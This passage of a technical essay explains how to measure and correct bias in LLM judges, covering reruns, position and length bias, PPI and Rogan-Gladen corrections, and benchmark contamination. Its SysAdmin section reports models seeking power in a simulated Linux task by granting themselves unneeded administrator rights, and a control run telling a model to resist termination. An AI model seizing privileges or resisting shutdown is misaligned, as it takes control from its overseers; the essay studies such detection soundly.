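| 200 | 2 | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.6 points |

Rerunning the same 100 probes, however many times, would lower the standard error only to 3.5 points. Adding 34 probes and running all 134 once each would lower it as much.

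So when runs are the only cost, a new probe is always worth more than a rerun, provided the probes differ at all. But somebody may have to write and check each new probe. The best number of runs is then:

R = √((variance within × cost of a new probe) ÷ (variance between × cost of a run))

In the example, running every probe a second time is worthwhile once a new probe costs more than six times as much as a run. If a new probe costs 100 times as much as a run, it is best to run each probe about six times.

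Zhou, Wen and colleagues use the same formula in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) to measure how much reruns help on programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little randomness for reruns to average out. For the median model, even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the interval by only 14%. The better reason they give for a second or third run is that one run cannot separate the two kinds of variance. An evaluator needs a few reruns anyway as a baseline for flips.

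Judges also tend to repeat their mistakes. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the main set of items, the correlation between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, majority voting helped only slightly: a single verdict from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and the majority of five verdicts was right 48.2% of the time.

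Setting the judge's temperature to zero to remove randomness can change the bias itself. If a judge picks the first answer with 60% probability on every probe, its signed bias is +0.20. At temperature zero it always gives its most likely verdict, so its signed bias becomes +1. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. If the judge gives its verdict in a single token without reasoning first, the evaluator can instead read off the probability of each verdict, which removes the within-probe variance without reruns.

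### Differences between judges

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) looks for errors that more items cannot remove when LLM judges compare AI systems. Nine judges scored every answer three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) responding to items from three public benchmarks. The study is a single-author preprint, and its data are available only on request, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimates.

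Anand splits each score into separate effects for the system, the item, the judge and their combinations. When two systems face the same items and judges, the difficulty of the items and the general strictness of the judges cancel out. Four terms remain:

error variance = SI ÷ items + SJ ÷ judges + SIJ ÷ (items × judges) + E ÷ (items × judges × runs)

SI is large if systems do well on different items. SJ is large if some judges consistently rate a particular system higher than other judges do. SIJ covers disagreements specific to one combination of system, item and judge, and E is the random variation between runs. The SJ term does not depend on the number of items, so with a single judge, adding items does not reduce it.

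This term limits how reliable a single judge can be. Reliability here is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance, and researchers often require at least 0.8. On MT-Bench items, Anand estimated the limit for one judge at 0.60 using all nine judges, including one deliberately weak and one outdated, and at 0.798 using only the six current judges. The 95% interval for the second estimate runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the limit may be above 0.8, although Anand concludes that one current judge cannot reach 0.8 on this benchmark with any number of items.

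The limit nearly disappeared when judges chose between two answers instead of scoring one. Anand had four judges compare answers from 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini's answers on 24 items, in both orders. The estimated limit rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. This may be partly because judges use a scale differently. If one judge spreads its scores from 1 to 5 and another stays between 3 and 4, they disagree about how much better one answer is even when they agree on which is better.

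Pairwise choice introduces position bias, though. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, a signed bias of about +0.09. Anand notes that this gap exceeds the median gain of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. A fairer comparison uses the increase in a new system's win rate when it is always shown first, which is about 4.3 points over the average of the two orders and still more than half of that median gain.

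The advantage also varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Subtracting the average advantage from every system's result would overcorrect some and undercorrect others. Some of this spread, especially the maximum, is probably sampling error, because each system had only about 20 usable items.

A bias profile usually describes one fixed judge, so differences between judges add no error, and more probes do improve the estimate. But any other choice the evaluator makes only once can still act like the SJ term. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, for instance, used the same padding text in every verbosity probe. If true biases towards different padding texts have a standard deviation of 0.08, using a single text leaves an uncertainty of about ±0.16 in the general length bias, even with a million probes. Using five texts reduces it to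 about ±0.07.

High reliability also does not rule out a bias that all the judges share. Answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on Anand's public benchmarks. Some of that variance may reflect real differences in quality, but if every judge overrates long answers, the resulting score gaps are counted in the formula as true differences between systems. A length probe could reveal this error even when comparing several judges would not.

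### Stored replies

Anand's judges at first looked perfectly consistent because the service that passed prompts to the models stored their replies and returned the stored copy whenever a prompt was repeated. As a result, 99.8% of the repeated verdicts were copies, and the estimated random variation was zero. Anand discovered this from the response identifiers in the logs.

Cached replies would also distort a bias profile. If a judge changes 5% of its verdicts by chance, a rerun that returns cached replies shows a baseline of zero, and the evaluator wrongly attributes all of those flips to the irrelevant feature. Norman and colleagues turned caching off for their repeated runs. It is also sensible to check that every reply has a new identifier.

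A judge can be truly consistent and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose self-agreement across repeated runs was above 0.95. Yet the share of verdicts for the first answer was 19 points away from an even split for Qwen and 12.5 points away for Gemini.

### New versions and new prompts

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026) audited four Qwen3 models of different sizes and four successive MiniMax releases on LLMBar, a benchmark of difficult answer pairs. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen model, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax releases. The verbosity rate, measured with the fixed padding text, was 54.7% for the smallest Qwen model and about 13% for the MiniMax releases.

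The audit does not report how many of LLMBar's 419 items it used for these probes, but the published rates are consistent with 300. With 300 probes, the gap of at least 17 points between Qwen and MiniMax on the order swap is about five standard errors, so it is clearly real.

The three-point spread among the MiniMax releases, by contrast, could be sampling error. If all four had a true flip rate of 13% and flipped independently, sampling error would separate the highest and lowest by about four points on average. Even if the two extreme releases shared most of their flips, with both flipping on 10% of items, the remaining flips would split about 14 to 5 between them, which gives a p-value of 0.06 on the exact McNemar's test. The audit is poor evidence that the releases differ, but it is also too small to show that they are equally biased, so one release's profile cannot safely be used for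 the next.

Norman and colleagues report larger changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of verdicts for the first answer was 0.2 points from an even split, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 3.8 points away. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, the distances were 5.3 and 8.3 points. These rates come from 2,391 comparisons, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions. If comparisons on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,391 comparisons carry about as much information as 600 independent ones. If a quarter of the comparisons were also directional, a gap of around three points would be borderline significant. These results don't settle whether the newer releases are more biased, but they give no reason to assume that an upgrade removes the bias.

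Position bias can also differ greatly between judges from different developers. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs of summaries and the first slot in both orders on one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts on the same material were 68 and 38. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues had found Claude Haiku 4.5 to be 4.1 points from an even split. The two studies used different prompts and different material, and either difference could explain why their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 differ.

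A change of settings can have opposite effects on different judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that turning on a model's reasoning mode made it more robust to every bias tested. But in Soumik's study, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o favour longer answers.

### One bias on nine datasets

The subject matter can change a bias as much as the choice of judge does. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, took answers from nine benchmarks and added misleading cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. The table shows how far three unfavourable cues moved the average score that Llama-3.1-8B gave, on a scale from 1 to 10.

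| Unfavourable cue | Smallest shift | Largest shift | Average over nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | −1.03 (medical research) | −2.46 (common sense) | −1.56 |
| Authority | −0.32 (social reasoning) | −1.25 (medical research) | −0.79 |
| Author's social group | −0.55 (school maths) | −2.03 (social stereotypes) | −0.94 |

Each figure comes from 500 questions and has a standard error of about 0.07. If a cue had the same true effect on all nine datasets, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 0.2 points between the largest and smallest shifts. The observed gaps are between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

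Of these three cues, majority opinion had the largest effect on common-sense questions, authority on medical ones and social group on questions about stereotypes. An evaluator who tested only common-sense questions would have overestimated the majority-opinion effect on medical answers by a factor of more than two. Another 500 common-sense questions would have made the estimate more precise without correcting that error. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found a similar pattern for judges of software, where the size and even the direction of a bias depended on whether the task was to write code, repair it or test it.

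Some findings do transfer between judges. Across all seven judges that Xu and colleagues tested, unfavourable cues lowered scores more than favourable cues raised them, and this held under four versions of the prompt. But the average drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Earlier results can therefore suggest which biases to test for, but they are a poor guide to how large those biases will be in a new judge.

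### When to measure again

An evaluator should measure the profile again whenever the model version, prompt, scoring format, reasoning mode or temperature changes. A new subject area or kind of answer also needs new probes of its own. Some model names are aliases that a developer can point to a newer version without notice, so the profile should record the dated version. Changing the provider matters less, though a short check is still worthwhile. In Anand's data, the provider accounted for at most 5% as much disagreement as a change of model did.

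A new version of the judge does not always need a full set of new measurements immediately. If the evaluator has saved the old judge's verdict on every probe, they can run the new judge on the same probes and make a paired comparison. As calculated earlier, 108 to 202 independent probes are enough to detect a change in the flip rate from 20% to 10%. If the comparison shows no significant change, the evaluator still needs an equivalence test to rule out a change large enough to matter before they can keep using the old profile.

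## Correcting scores with a measured error rate

An evaluator with an up-to-date profile may want to use it to correct the judge's scores. This is easy for position bias. Suppose model A wins 58% of its comparisons with model B when its answer comes first and 44% when it comes second. Averaging the two rates gives 51% and removes the average effect of order without requiring an estimate of its size. Since the correction comes from A's own comparisons, it also works when the judge's position bias varies from model to model, as it did in Anand's data.

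Length bias doesn't cancel like this. In real comparisons the longer answer is sometimes better, so an evaluator can't infer from a score of +0.30 on padded answers how many real verdicts length changed, or how many of those changes were mistakes. To find out, people have to grade a sample of real outputs. The methods below use these labels to correct for the judge's total error, whatever mix of biases and other mistakes caused it.

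### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the oldest of these methods in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to judges that pass or fail each output. Passes come from two sources, correct outputs that the judge accepts and incorrect outputs that it wrongly accepts:

pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

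Solving for the accuracy gives the correction:

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 700 of 1,000 outputs. The corrected accuracy is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 66.7%. At that accuracy, the judge would pass about 600 of 667 correct outputs and 100 of 333 incorrect ones, which adds up to the 700 observed.

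This judge overstates the model's accuracy by 3.3 points, but it would understate the accuracy of a model that is right more than 75% of the time. At 75%, wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers cancel out. Above that, wrongly failed answers outnumber wrongly passed ones, so a model with 95% accuracy would get a pass rate of only 87%. The judge therefore makes good and bad models look more alike than they are.

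The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Dividing by J restores the scores to their proper range but also magnifies their errors.

### The uncertainty of the correction

The pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity are all estimates. Each adds its own sampling variance, multiplied by the square of how strongly the corrected accuracy responds to it. For n judged outputs, m₁ labelled correct items and m₀ labelled incorrect ones, with p as the pass rate and a as the corrected accuracy:

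variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − a)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + a² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

The first term comes from the judged outputs and the other two from the labelled items. In the example:

| Judged outputs | Labelled items of each class | Share of variance from labelled items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 86% | ±12.6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | almost all | ±11.6 points |
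| 1,000 | 500 | 38% | ±6.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | almost all | ±3.7 points |

With 50 labelled items of each class, running the judge on a million outputs instead of a thousand narrows the interval by only one point. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 70% ± 2.8 points, which looks far more precise but excludes the corrected value of 66.7%.

The formula has the same weakness as the normal approximation for flip rates. If the judge makes no mistakes on the labelled correct items, the sensitivity term is zero. The 2025 paper therefore adds one imaginary success and one failure to each class of labelled items, and about two of each to the judged outputs. With 1,000 outputs and 50 labels per class, the resulting interval is 55% to 81%.

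The paper also recommends a pilot of about ten labels per class to decide how to divide the rest. In the example the best division is 57 to 43, so an even split would work almost as well. The division matters more for a very weak model. If this judge passed only 30% of the outputs, the corrected accuracy would be zero, and only the labels for incorrect items would narrow the interval. But people have to grade outputs to find the incorrect ones, so when a third are incorrect, finding 50 takes about 150 labels.

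### Prediction-powered inference

If people grade 100 randomly chosen outputs and the evaluator ignores the judge's verdicts, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 66.7% is about ±9.2 points, narrower than the ±12.6 points that the Rogan-Gladen correction gave with 100 labels. That correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the graded outputs were correct, which is direct evidence of accuracy.

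Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses this evidence as well. Suppose the judge grades all 1,000 outputs, and people grade a random 100 of them. On those 100, the judge passes 74 and the people pass 70, so the judge's pass rate is 4 points too high. On the other 900, the judge passes 70%. PPI subtracts the 4 points to estimate an accuracy of 66%.

Another way to reach 66% is to start from the human figure of 70%. The judge passed more of the 100 labelled outputs than of the rest, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain too many good answers. PPI lowers the human figure by the full difference of 4 points. A refined version called PPI++ lowers it by only part of the difference, depending on how closely the judge tracks the human labels:

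estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the best λ here is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 67.7%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. For a true accuracy of 66.7% and 100 random labels among 1,000 outputs, their formulas give:

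| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±12.8 points |
| PPI | ±8.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.5 points |

They prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. In simulations with 2,000 items and 20, 100 or 200 human labels, intervals from uncorrected scores often did not contain the true accuracy, while the corrected methods mostly reached their stated coverage. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

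The one real advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that the labelled items need not be a random sample of the outputs. It requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same on the labelled items as on the rest. Suppose the evaluator deliberately labels 50 correct and 50 incorrect items. The example judge passes 60 of these 100, which is 10 points above the true rate of 50%. PPI would subtract all 10 points from the judge's score and arrive at 60%, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 66.7%.

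### False positives at high agreement

Many researchers check a judge against a few human grades, report high agreement and then run ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo simulated this practice while developing the evalstats package, using two equally good conditions (such as two prompts) and a judge with a bias that could favour one of them. A valid test should find a difference 5% of the time.

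For ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement lowered the false-positive rate, but it could still be about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement).

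If a judge rates one prompt's outputs 0.2 points too high, random error in its other ratings can hide the difference. A judge that agrees more closely with people has less random error, so the same 0.2 points are more likely to be statistically significant. How often this happens with real judges depends on their biases. Arawjo chose simulated biases that would be difficult for the tests to handle, so 37% isn't a prediction for real judges. But the result shows that high agreement with people can't replace a correction.

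Arawjo also gives a made-up example of length bias. A new prompt improves a model's writing by 1.5 points out of 25 but shortens its answers, and the judge gives longer answers higher scores. On 60 items, the judge scores the new prompt 0.08 points lower, and the judge's agreement with human grades is 0.83. A PPI correction with 15 human-graded items per prompt puts the new prompt ahead by 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32, and the user doesn't need to know that length caused the error.

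The evalstats package applies PPI++ corrections to nine common significance tests, and in the simulations these kept false positives near 5%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, chosen at random and never used for tuning the judge. For paired comparisons, people should grade the same items under every condition. The number of labels that the corrected result is worth depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones:

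effective labels = human labels ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels ÷ all items))

In the simulations, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 multiplied the value of the labels by 1.57 on average, and one with a ρ² of 0.6 multiplied it by about 2.3. At a ρ² of 0.2, the worst-case gain was only 6%, and Arawjo advises against using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2.

Thirty labels are a minimum for a valid test, but they won't give a precise score. With 1,000 items and a ρ² of 0.4, they give about as much precision as 49 labels would on their own. For a model that is right two thirds of the time, the interval is still about ±13 points.

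### The limit on label savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that better statistics can't raise these savings much. An unbiased method that uses only the scores, and ignores the content of each item, can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), however many outputs the judge grades. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most 0.5. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

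Suppose, for example, that a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the judge also makes 10 mistakes. The most useful judge with that many mistakes rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, so only half of its rejections are right. Its ρ² is 0.44, which makes the labels as informative as 1.8 times as many without the judge. If the judge instead made all its mistakes by accepting wrong answers, it would accept every answer and wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed.

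The condition fits the situation where people most want an automated judge, when a new model may be better than any available grader. It may not hold if judging is easier than answering, for instance because the judge has a reference answer or a checklist. In experiments on MMLU (a multiple-choice test) and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones.

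Tests on real data show smaller savings still. Chen and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They treated a random 10% as labelled and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge every comparison. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for the win rate had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ and two equivalent methods | 27 to 30 points |
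| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so even the best correction did not reduce the number of labels needed here. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and estimating λ from so few votes adds some uncertainty. The uncorrected scores were not a usable alternative, because for several combinations of judge and model pair their intervals never contained the true win rate.

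Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked when calibrating a judge takes fewer labels than grading the model's outputs directly. Eight models checked each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, giving 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. Calibration needed fewer labels in only six of these pairs, and in none of the 56 pairs tested on a benchmark with images. It saved the most labels when GPT-5.5 checked the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where direct grading would have taken 1.45 times as many. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as direct grading.

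These figures make the judge look more useful than it would be in practice, because they assume unlimited free verdicts and an ideal division of the labels. But Choi and colleagues used the Rogan-Gladen formula. PPI++ can fall back on the human labels when the judge is poor, so in large samples it should do no worse than direct grading. The result from Choi and colleagues is a good reason to avoid Rogan-Gladen when a random labelled sample is available, but it doesn't show that judges are useless for the other 50 pairs.

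### Reusing a calibration for another model

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity requires human labels, which are expensive. Values measured on one model's outputs can be reused for later models only if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge that often marks fluent wrong answers as correct will have a lower specificity on a model that writes more fluently.

Suppose the example judge's specificity is 0.7 on the first model and 0.6 on the second, whose true accuracy is also 66.7%. The judge passes 73.3% of the second model's outputs. Correcting that score with the first model's specificity gives 72.2%, which is 5.6 points too high. The lower specificity raised the pass rate by only 3.3 points, but the correction divides that by J, which is 0.6. At a J of 0.2, the same 3.3 points would become an error of almost 17 points.

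*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on two MMLU-Pro subjects, where the right answers are known. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Method | Biology, Mistral judge | Biology, Gemma judge | Maths, Mistral judge | Maths, Gemma judge |
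|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges scored it lower, and the shared calibration made this error about two to three times as large. The 95% intervals from the shared calibration were −49 to −19 and −34 to −12, so an evaluator would have confidently picked the wrong model. Separate Rogan-Gladen calibrations avoided this mistake, but their intervals were about 100 points wide or more.

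Differences in the judges' J between the evaluated models explain the failure. On Qwen's biology answers, J was 0.38 for Mistral and 0.53 for Gemma 4, but on Gemma 3's answers it was only 0.09 and 0.18. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each evaluated model, along with the difference and its interval, before sharing a calibration. This would have given a clear warning in biology, but in maths the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the shared calibration still found a significant gap between two practically equal models. A non-significant difference in J from a small sample is weak evidence that models can share a calibration.

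In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size by about ten points with both judges. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the human-labelled items. If both estimates used the same human-labelled items, a single unlucky sample could explain both errors.

The safest plan is therefore to label a fresh random sample of each new model's outputs, though this requires much of the labeling that the shared calibration was meant to avoid.

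### Errors in the human labels

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* states this assumption and leaves disagreement between graders to future work. If the labels are wrong, the correction moves the score towards the one that would result if the graders had labelled every output.

Suppose the graders mislabel 5% of outputs at random and the true accuracy is 66.7%. They would mark 65% as correct, so both PPI and Rogan-Gladen, with a random labelled sample, would converge on 65%. A hundred times as many labels would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error. Random mistakes at this rate also shrink differences between models by a tenth, so a true gap of 10 points would look like 9.

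Graders' mistakes in one direction can cancel the correction. If the graders accept every correct answer and also a tenth of the incorrect ones, they mark 70% of the answers as correct. This matches the example judge's pass rate, so the evaluator would conclude that the judge's scores need no correction.

The worst case for bias measurement is a human grader who shares the judge's bias. If people also prefer longer answers regardless of content, their labels will match the judge's mistakes, and the correction won't remove the length bias. Adding more graders with the same preference won't help. Padded probes can still expose the bias, so an evaluator needs them even after collecting human labels.

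Label errors distort results most when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful and graders mislabel 5% at random, they will mark 5.9% as harmful, and most of those labels will be wrong. Having a second person check every positive label is therefore worthwhile for rare behaviours.

### Rare behaviour in the SysAdmin evaluation

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether AI models seek power, for instance by giving themselves administrator rights they don't need. Seven models worked as system administrators on a simulated Linux machine, completing 2,800 tasks in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the records and flagged 51 of them (1.8%).

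Two human annotators then reviewed all 51 flagged records and a random sample of 51 unflagged ones.

| Judge's verdict | All records | Reviewed | Power-seeking according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 51 | 51 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 2,749 | 51 | 0 |

The annotators rejected 11 of the flags. They also checked more unflagged records, though the paper does not give the number, and again found no power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues then assumed that all 2,749 unflagged records were benign, which they list as a limitation. Under this assumption, the sensitivity is 100%, the specificity is 99.6% and the corrected rate is 40 in 2,800, or 1.4%. The rate ranged from zero to 5.6% across models.

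The review of the flagged records is reliable because it covered all of them, and it removes the false alarms without a formula. The sensitivity is much less certain. The judge had flagged all 40 confirmed cases, so the number of cases it missed can be estimated only from the unflagged sample.

The judge could have missed many cases of power-seeking even though the sample of 51 unflagged records contained none. If 155 of the 2,749 unflagged records contained power-seeking, a random sample of 51 would have a 5% chance of containing none. The true rate would then be 195 in 2,800, or 7.0%, and the judge would have flagged only about a fifth of the cases. The corrected rate of 1.4% is still the best single estimate from these labels, but they are also compatible with a rate five times as high.

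Each of the 51 sampled records stands for about 54 unflagged ones, so a single missed case in the sample would have raised the estimated rate from 1.4% to 3.4% and lowered the sensitivity from 100% to 43%.

The paper's standard error formula omits this uncertainty because its sensitivity term is zero when the measured sensitivity is 100%. Adding an imaginary failure would make that term nonzero but would not fix the formula, which is valid only if the 40 confirmed cases are a random sample of all power-seeking cases, including those the judge missed.

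An evaluator also has to weight each of the 102 reviewed records by the number of records it represents before using the Rogan-Gladen formula. Half of the reviewed records are flagged ones, so without weights the judge's specificity is 51 out of 62, or 82%, and the corrected rate of power-seeking would be −19%.

Azarm and colleagues also ran a positive control, in which they told a model to acquire privileges and resist termination. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it is unlikely to miss blatant cases. But a model that seeks power without instructions may be less obvious about it.

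Reviewing more unflagged records would settle the question. If reviewers found no power-seeking in about 200 randomly chosen unflagged records, they could rule out 40 or more missed cases, the level at which the judge would be catching half of all cases or fewer. The additional checks may have covered that many records. To show a sensitivity above 80%, reviewers would have to rule out ten or more missed cases, which would require finding no power-seeking in about 710 records.

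## What happens when the probes become known

A bias profile is useful only if the judge treats the probes the way it treats ordinary answers. Once the probes are known, results on them can improve while grading in ordinary use stays as biased as before. This can happen in four ways:

| What happens | What improves | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Probes enter the judge's training data | Verdicts on those probes | Bias on new items |
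| Developers revise the prompt against the same probes | Measured bias of the chosen prompt | Much of its true bias |
| The judge recognises the form of a probe | Verdicts on anything that looks like a test | Verdicts on ordinary answers |
| Evaluated models learn what the judge rewards | The models' scores | The judge's bias and the quality of the answers |

### Probes in the training data

Suppose a judge's training data includes the pair of answers about water boiling on a mountain, one of them padded, along with a note that the right verdict is a tie. The judge can then call a tie on that pair and still prefer padded answers everywhere else.

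*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much training on test items can raise scores on ordinary benchmarks. It compares two fine-tuned versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every item in six benchmarks. The version trained on the benchmarks averaged 53.3% on them, compared with 42.5% for the clean version. The gain was 18 points on one set of competition maths problems and zero on another.

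Contamination also happens by accident, and it may be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits in which a new agent's output included hidden test requirements in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor's never did. The paper also describes a test of four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Given a few examples from a benchmark, some of them produced other complete items from it, including the answers.

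OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called that benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The pass rate of the leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited SWE-Bench Pro too. Much of the rise may be real progress, but nobody can tell how much from scores on public tasks alone.

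There is less evidence for judges, and it is more mixed. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which presents a series of reward models, found that some prompts in the models' training data matched prompts in RewardBench, a benchmark for judges and reward models. Removing the affected pairs cut the training set from 80,000 pairs to 77,000, and the models retrained on the smaller set scored higher in every category except chat. So contamination does not always inflate a score. A matching prompt may teach a judge little about which answer the benchmark marks as better, and the removed pairs may have been poor training data.

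A brief search found no study that compares the same judges on public and private bias probes, so it is unknown whether contamination has lowered published bias estimates, or by how much.

### The best of twenty prompts

Developers can also make a judge look better without any leak. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of the judge's prompt and keeps the one with the lowest measured flip rate. If every version has a true flip rate of 20%, the chosen one will be no better in use than the others, but its measured rate will usually be well below 20%.

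With 50 probes, each measured rate has a standard error of 5.7 points. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard errors below the mean, which would put the best prompt at about 9%. The exact binomial calculation gives 10%, or five flips in 50. With 500 probes, the standard error is 1.8 points and the best prompt averages about 17%.

These figures assume that the errors of the 20 prompts are independent, which is unlikely if every prompt runs on the same probes. A close pair of answers tends to flip under many prompts. If the results of any two prompts on the same probe have a correlation of r, then roughly:

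best measured rate = true rate − 1.87 × standard error × √(1 − r)

| Correlation between prompts | Best of 20, with 50 probes | Best of 20, with 500 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 17.7% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 18.5% |

The correlation helps because luck in the choice of probes moves all 20 rates together, so it does not make one prompt stand out. But if the 50 probes happen to be easier than average, all 20 rates will be too low, and comparing the prompts with each other will not reveal the error.

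Some prompts are better than others. Suppose the true flip rates vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the sampling errors are independent. With 50 probes, the selected prompt would have a measured rate of about 8% and a true rate of about 17%. With 500 probes, the measured rate would be about 13.5% and the true rate about 15%. The larger set gives a more accurate estimate and leads to a better choice of prompt.

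This calculation applies to a team that writes all its prompts in advance. A developer who reads the failed probes can distort the measurement more, because an instruction written for those items lowers the measured bias without relying on luck.

### Six rounds on the same 54 directories

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a real loop of this kind. The judge rated the code quality of 54 directories from 1 to 5, and the prompt was changed after each round to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. The loop measured overall accuracy instead of one bias, but reusing items causes the same problem.

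| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches, out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a second kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

All six rounds used the same 54 directories, and Wahi reports no held-out set for this loop. The paper concludes that asking for the reasons first was the only change that reliably helped.

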